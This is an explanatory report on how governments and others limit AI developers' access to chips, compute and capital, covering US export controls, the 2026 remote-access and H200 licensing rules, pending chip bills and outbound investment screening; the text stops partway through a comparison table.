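# Limiting or redirecting other AI developers' resources: export restrictions, investment screening and pressure on funding

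## What AI developers need and who can withhold it

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence depend on outside suppliers for computer chips and data-centre space, and on investors and paying customers for money. Whoever controls one of these resources can use it to slow a developer down. The United States has done this to Chinese developers since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Many governments also review who may invest in AI companies. Rival companies and safety campaigners cannot pass laws, so they try to influence a developer's investors, suppliers and customers. Supporters and critics disagree about whether these measures work, and often about what they are for.

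Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. A frontier developer is a company (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) or state body that trains the most capable models of its time. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, measured in time or capability.

### The shopping list

A frontier developer needs chips, and its chip suppliers need memory and highly specialised machine tools. It also needs buildings for the chips and electricity to run them. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and forecast internally that it would pass ten gigawatts in 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A developer needs capital, because it has to spend money before it earns revenue, as well as skilled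 staff and customers. It often wants access to other developers' models, to build on or learn from. For example, the US coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to the profile *Anthropic* by the investment research firm Sacra.

These items differ widely in cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion, or 56%, by Sacra's figures. The total includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding that charge, compute and infrastructure made up nearly two-thirds of expenses, and the rest covered salaries,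 marketing and everything else.

Chinese developers spend far less but divide their spending in much the same way. Epoch AI broke down the costs of two that went public in January 2026. Compute made up about 57% of expenses at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about 62% at Z.ai in the first half of that year, when Z.ai spent $312 million in total.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A developer that runs short of chips therefore has to choose between serving current customers and developing its next model.

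Capital matters mainly because compute is expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Many of those payments fall due in the 2030s and 2040s, but Anthropic had only $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. A developer on this scale has to keep raising money from outsiders, which gives them some influence, though how much is less clear. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's buildout as a test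 case and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

### From a chip design to a rented data centre

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Running an AI model consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and a GPU does thousands of these multiplications at once. Nvidia, a US company, dominates the market. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that AMD and Intel had narrowed Nvidia's technical advantage without much reducing its dominance.

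Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the big US designers of AI chips, do not manufacture them. They lay out the circuits with specialised software, supplied mainly by the US firms Cadence and Synopsys. A factory, nearly always one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, then prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy. MacroPolo says TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips and South Korea's Samsung is the only other firm able to make them at scale. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was at least a generation behind when MacroPolo compiled its guide.

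A processor is useless if data reaches it too slowly, so each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Three firms make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025 this memory accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then mounts processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. (China is strong in packaging and testing as a whole, with about a quarter of the world market by MacroPolo's count, but the work that AI chips need is mostly TSMC's.)

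The finished chips go into servers in data centres. A few very large companies own much of this capacity and rent it out over the internet. Their capital spending was heading for nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fell short of demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A developer can therefore use chips in another country without owning or importing them. This is usually called remote access, and it complicates any rule about where chips may go.

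Renting compute also makes developers dependent on their competitors. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have all invested in it, buy its models and sell competing AI products. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has also arranged to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has its own frontier developer, SpaceXAI. In response, Anthropic is leasing data centres set up for its own use, but it still needs partners to find the land, the power and much of the financing.

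The main bottleneck in the supply chain changes over time. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four US designers took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main shortage. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Advanced wafers have been easier to get because phones and personal computers also use them. AI chips took only about 11% of the supply in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could outbid other buyers. Epoch AI expects wafers to become scarcer as newer AI chips move to the most advanced production lines.

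### Why chips are easier to withhold than ideas

Chips are physical goods, so officials can count them, stop them at a border and ask sellers who bought them. Because so few firms make the critical parts, a government that wants to block supply needs to deal with only a few companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a developer with a large stock of good ones still falls behind if it cannot buy the next ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI has doubled about every 1.4 years. The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

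Ideas can be valuable to AI developers and, unlike physical goods, can cross borders without customs officers seeing them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. A competitor who finds out which experiments worked can skip many of them.

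Whether a developer can withhold a model depends on how it releases it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can sell access and cut off any customer it likes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and the developer has no practical way to take them back after publication. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) traced how such models spread. It found that researchers in China and the United States worked with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that Chinese programmers made heavy use of American ones. US patents hardly mention Chinese models, but Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution discourages people from naming the models in patents more than from using them.

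A developer that already has the ideas still needs chips to run a downloaded model or test a copied method. Withholding chips therefore limits what it can do with that knowledge, though a more efficient method may need fewer chips.

### Where the two countries stand

In late 2026 US companies have the strongest models and the most compute, while Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Epoch AI counted five US developers at the frontier of compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The leading Chinese developers include Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity skills, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap in revenue was much wider. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the first half of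 2025, while Anthropic had about $4.5 billion in the full year, by Epoch AI's figures. American cloud firms sell access to Moonshot's very large Kimi K3, so some of the competition already takes place inside the United States.

### Who interferes, and what they want

Governments have the strongest tools, since they can forbid a sale and punish the seller. Companies can refuse to supply a rival, buy up what the rival needs, or lobby a government to act for them. Safety campaigners have no chips to withhold and no legal authority, so they try to persuade the companies and governments that have them, along with the investors and customers whose money a developer needs.

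Knowing who is behind a measure is not enough to know its aim. One aim is to keep capable AI away from a hostile country's armed forces and intelligence services. Another is commercial advantage. A third is to keep a lead in AI, which some people value for national power and others because they hope the leader will use some of the extra time to work on safety. A fourth is to slow everyone down, including companies in one's own country. A government may hold several of these aims at once. Jin and colleagues describe US policy over the past decade as a dual strategy of speeding up AI at home while restricting China's access to the infrastructure for it, which is not a policy of slowing everyone. A company that asks for tighter rules on foreign rivals may sincerely fear for national security and also stand to make money, and outsiders will struggle to tell which motive matters more.

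The US restrictions on memory exports to China served some aims but not others. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls effectively closed that market. US chip designers were increasing their own orders at the same time, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's supply. The restrictions served US defence aims by leaving China with less memory for AI chips. They also meant that US chip designers had fewer competing buyers and that US AI developers could expect to keep more of their lead. But they did little to slow AI as a whole, because memory makers still sold practically everything they could produce.

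### Withholding, raising the price, redirecting

The memory controls had two effects. They withheld memory from Chinese buyers, who could no longer get it lawfully at any price, and they redirected the same supply to other buyers. Supply can also be redirected without a law, when one buyer secures much of it. Nvidia has secured about 650,000 wafers of TSMC's advanced packaging for 2026, roughly half of the projected output, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*, and other chip designers must compete for the rest. Such purchases deprive other buyers only when supply is scarce, whereas a ban works even when supply is plentiful, provided that the sellers are few and obey it.

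Raising the price of a resource is milder than withholding it, and the effect depends on how much money the buyer has. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals, Rijo reported. This spending and the charge for donations helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the previous quarter into a $567 million loss, but Anthropic still got the compute and kept operating. MiniMax, which had $53 million of revenue and $314 million of expenses in the first nine months of 2025, would have had much less room to pay extra.

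Governments can produce any of these effects with an export control, a law that requires companies to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain buyers. Refusing the licence withholds the goods, and granting it late or with costly conditions raises their price. Officials also decide how powerful a chip must be before its seller needs a licence, and small changes to the rules can have large effects. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that one recent revision of the US rules could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

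## How chip, cloud and model export restrictions work

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence and who gets one. Its regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the bureau change them without consulting the public first. Between October 2022 and November 2026, it revised the rules for AI chips at least half a dozen times, once because Nvidia had designed new chips to fit just under the old limits.

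### What triggers a licence

Sellers check each product against a list of controlled goods. The entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, sets out how powerful a chip must be for the controls to apply. Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on its destination. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. That group includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea.

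An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. For example, a company needs a licence if it knows that its product will go into a missile or a factory for advanced chips, even if the product would not otherwise need one. In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the product will be used this way, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking.

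End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on it since 2019. A listed company can try to get round the control by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the extension on hold within weeks, after a trade truce with China.

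TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so these controls would achieve little if they applied only to goods leaving American ports. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Shipping an Nvidia chip directly from Taiwan to China requires US permission because TSMC's factory uses American machines and Nvidia's engineers used American design software. In 2020 the United States applied a version of this rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips. Foreign companies mostly comply because they depend on American suppliers and the US could add them to the Entity List.

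### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure of an AI chip is its total processing performance, or TPP, which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The regulations count each of these steps as two operations, which gives the formula:

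TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that advantage. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, is the chip at the centre of the current rules. It can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Calculating TPP from Nvidia's specification sheet may give a figure twice as high, because the headline speeds are for calculations in which half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The regulations use the speed without skipping.

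### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The first rules on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence for China only if a chip was powerful enough by an early version of this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had nearly all the processing power of its best chips but exchanged data more slowly.

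The bureau dropped the data-exchange test a year later. Under the October 2023 rules, any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise wire many small chips together. The rules also required licences for dozens of other countries, many in the Middle East and Central Asia, and for companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

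Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,368, just below one of the lower limits. The H20 had very fast memory, which matters a great deal when a model answers users' questions, but TPP does not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 too, and that summer the government agreed to grant the licences.

### Memory and chipmaking tools

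A country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, so the United States also restricts the machines and expertise needed to make them. The October 2022 rules required licences for American machines going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They also barred American citizens and residents from supporting those factories without permission, and US toolmakers pulled their engineers out. The Netherlands and Japan also have important toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, and both governments adopted their own controls in 2023 after pressure from Washington.

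In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which added more types of chipmaking tool to the control list and extended US jurisdiction to many foreign-made tools. A tool can fall under the rule because it contains a chip made with American technology, as nearly all modern ones do. The bureau exempted Japan and the Netherlands on the grounds that they had similar controls. On the same day it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese chipmakers, toolmakers and their suppliers.

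The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory that moves data in and out at more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. Every type in production at the time exceeded that limit.

The controls on chipmaking tools still have gaps. ASML cannot sell its extreme ultraviolet machines in China, but it still sells older types there, and engineers can keep machines already in China running for years with spare parts and maintenance. US officials have pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments for years to restrict both sales and servicing, and a bill now before Congress would force action.

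### The Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

By the end of 2024, the controls on China had given Chinese companies a reason to find chips in other countries. In its last week in office, the Biden administration responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that varied by destination. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compared it to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War.

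The rule placed each country in one of three groups. A small group of close allies had almost unlimited access to chips, and China and the other embargoed countries had none. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national cap on total TPP, which for most of them was about 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H200s. Companies could get more by meeting US security conditions.

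Governments in the middle group objected, and so did Nvidia and other sellers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Parts of the text repeated older guidance that exporters still relied on, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that nobody could be sure which parts still applied.

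A less famous rule from the same week survived. It targets front companies, through which a Chinese designer could order chips from a manufacturer such as TSMC and pass them on to a listed firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires manufacturers to presume that any advanced processor they make is a restricted AI chip. A manufacturer can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

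### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security formalized the policy on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The new rule kept the licence requirement but changed how officials judge applications. They had worked under a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless the applicant showed a strong reason to approve. They now review applications for certain chips going to China or Macau case by case. A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which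 excludes new chips designed for China.

The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The bureau's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so officials appear to have drawn the limits around these two products. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well outside them. The B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000.

An applicant must supply a long certificate, much of which concerns supply to US customers. The company must show that its exports to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of its advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users. This is hard to promise when US customers will buy nearly everything that TSMC can produce.

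The rule also limits the total TPP of a product that a company exports to China and Macau to 50% of the total TPP of the same product that it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. For a single chip model, this is equivalent to a cap on shipments, which is how the bureau's introduction to the rule describes it. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China. The count starts when the product first went on sale in the United States, so a chip that sold well there for two years has a large export allowance even if American buyers have since moved on to better chips.

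Other conditions concern the buyer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and describe how the buyer will guard them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote customers who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who belong to companies from those places. Unless the bureau agrees, the buyer may not give the weights (learned parameters) of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application. It is hard to see how US officials would detect a transfer of weights inside China.

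Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample it selects from each batch, and it checks that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore travel to the United States before it can go to China, which gives the government a way to collect its share. Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips the day before the rule took effect, with exemptions for most chips that stay in the country.

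The softer policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume denial if a company wants to ship H200s to China from a third country. They also presume denial for shipments to a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia, so on paper a Chinese developer has a better chance of getting H200s at home.

The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but the rule has produced little lasting trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence, although it still earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

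### Renting chips outside China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent one. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. A data centre in Singapore or Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese developer train models on them from Beijing.

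The rule that changed this took effect on 19 November 2026. Its origins are unusual: according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for all AI.)

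The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", but some press coverage has confused the location of the data centre with that of the customer's headquarters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, correctly describes a rule about third-party data centres abroad, but the article's summary line places them "in arms-embargoed nations". Chips bound for those countries already needed a licence, and the new rule is aimed at data centres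 in places such as Malaysia that serve Chinese companies.

A large amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the threshold when it provides its 758th H200. Computer makers usually put eight of these chips in a server, so that many chips would take 95 servers, enough to fill a modest room. It takes fewer chips to cross the threshold if they are more powerful, as these figures from the manufacturers' specifications show.

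| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No | 334 |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. A customer with 757 H200s, just under the threshold, could repeat that run in about five months. The threshold therefore allows serious work, but not training a late-2026 frontier model in any reasonable time.

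The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked sites. Sites are linked if operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 800 H200s to a Chinese developer, half at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a licence. If they are separate, each provides about 6.3 million and the rule does not apply. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how this counting works, and suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping Chinese customers' computing separate.

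The rule also covers chips that companies bought before they had any Chinese customers. If the Malaysian operator had bought its H200s for local banks and later rented them to the Chinese developer, the change of use would require a licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule, because this control lacks the usual US exemption for foreign goods with small amounts of American content.

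Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January. As of early December 2026, it is not yet clear how many operators will apply, drop their Chinese customers or continue without a licence.

Two features soften the rule. Officials review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, could presumably keep renting chips abroad to pick videos, but not to train a large language model above the threshold. The same chips can do either job, and an operator may struggle to tell which one its customer is running.

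The bureau still regulates the movement and use of the physical chip, and has not declared remote access to be an export. The new licence requirement depends on what the person who ships or holds the chip knows. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. A Chinese company renting chips inside the United States appears to fall outside the new control, because no chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable", and companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to contest them.

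### Five more countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when no Chinese company is involved. The bureau considers the risk that chips sent there will be passed on to unlicensed buyers unacceptable. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. The bureau also threatens import restrictions or tougher licensing against countries that tolerate evasion.

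The same document formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule. It removes the worldwide licence requirement and restores the country coverage of the October 2023 rules, with the five countries added. Morrison Foerster notes that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide. US law will therefore continue to cover an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan wherever it is going, even if exports to most destinations need no licence.

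The November rule also tightens controls on front companies. Chip designers based in countries that need a licence for AI chips, or with a parent company there, have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that their product is a restricted chip. This mainly affects Chinese companies that want a foreign factory to make advanced processors for them.

These changes replaced a plan to ration chips across most of the world with one that targets particular customers and a few suspect locations. The new plan is easier for allies to accept and cheaper for Nvidia, but it depends much more on private companies knowing who their customers really are, because a data-centre operator has to trace a customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent.

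### Controls on models

The Diffusion Rule contained the first US export control on AI models themselves. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from allied countries. Open-weight models were exempt, and US export law generally does not cover freely available information.

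In May 2025 the administration declined to enforce the package that included the model control, and the November 2026 rule deleted the control without replacing it with another on model weights. No developer ever had to apply for a licence under it. The bureau now controls rented computing at a level far below the one at which it once planned to control the resulting models. A data centre with 757 H200s, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

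Some older rules can still apply to models. A company would normally need a licence to send closed weights to an organisation on the Entity List, as it would for other American technology. But developers of closed models usually sell access rather than send out weights. According to Wiley, the bureau has long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its US servers but cannot download it. A customer abroad can therefore use a frontier model without any export taking place, and developers that refuse to serve Chinese companies do so mostly by choice.

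### The bills before Congress

A president can undo any of these rules as quickly as the bureau can write them. Many members of Congress want limits that would be harder to reverse, and three bills have advanced together. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

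The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. This is already the administration's policy, so the bill would mainly stop the president from changing it. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) adds that the bill bars blanket approvals. According to Faisal, Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, would stay under case-by-case review.

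Faisal reports that the Chip Security Act, which addresses diversion, would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking the location of exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. In a step towards such tracking, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

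The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. An earlier version banned servicing of restricted tools in China. After negotiations, the bill would instead require US permission for that servicing, according to Faisal.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives in January 2026. It would give the bureau explicit power to control remote access without having to find a chip that had crossed a border. The November rule has since achieved part of the bill's purpose. The AI OVERWATCH Act also includes language, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

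Similar efforts have failed before, including in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the previous defence bill. That act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, a requirement that the H200 certificates revived in some form weeks later. Opposition has been weaker this time. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the package needed from congressional leaders.

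None of the bills is law yet. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would further restrict China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and Trump would have to sign it.

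## How governments screen investment in AI companies

Investment screening limits who can fund or own a developer, whereas export controls limit what it can buy. Outbound screening applies to a country's own people and firms when they invest abroad, and inbound screening applies to foreigners who want to buy domestic companies or take stakes in them. The defence bill that Congress passed in December 2025 put into law an outbound programme that stops Americans from funding certain Chinese technology companies. The defence bill now before Congress also includes restrictions on Chinese AI.

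### From an executive order to the COINS Act

Until recently the United States screened only inbound investment. Some members of Congress tried to add outbound rules in 2018, but business groups objected and the proposals were mostly dropped, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). In August 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The resulting Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025.

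The programme prohibits the investments that the government considers most dangerous and requires investors to notify the Treasury of some others. Officials do not approve or refuse each deal, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited or must be reported. If they get it wrong, the Treasury can fine them or make them sell the investment. The rules cover purchases of shares, some loans, joint ventures and new facilities in China. They also cover stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest there, but a passive investor may put up to $2 million into such a fund.

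Investors sent the Treasury only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That number is hard to interpret because investors don't report deals they decide not to make. The Treasury has enforced the rules on small deals. In July 2026 it fined a US company $200,000 for not reporting a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

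The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, put the programme into law for seven years, so a future president cannot end it simply by revoking Biden's order. The act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems (missiles and aircraft that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and extended the rules to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. In *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the new countries to make little difference because sanctions already keep most American money out of them. Congress left the Treasury to decide which technologies to prohibit.

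### The rule proposed in October 2026

The Treasury's proposal, published on 22 October 2026, would bind "US persons". Under the existing rules, that term includes US citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States, according to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*. American companies are also responsible for foreign companies they control.

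An American who works for a foreign investor has duties too. Under the current rules, an American partner at a London fund may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for a US fund. The proposal would also require that partner to notify the Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they direct, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). (Scott Bessent is the Treasury Secretary.)

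The proposal would cover more companies, including those based in China, those at least half owned by Chinese entities, and any foreign company where a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct management. The Treasury would also consider where a company does most of its business, regardless of where it says it is headquartered. According to Rhodium Group, the rule could cover a start-up in Singapore because a Chinese citizen runs it. The proposal lists the same countries as the COINS Act except Venezuela, according to Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

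The biggest change for AI is that the proposal would remove the tiers. The current definition of an AI system is already broad and includes most software that uses a model to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Two tests narrow the current rules, one for the system's purpose and one for the computing operations used to train it. The proposal would drop both tests and prohibit investment in any covered company that develops any AI system. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) calls this "significantly more restrictive".

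| What the Chinese company develops | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
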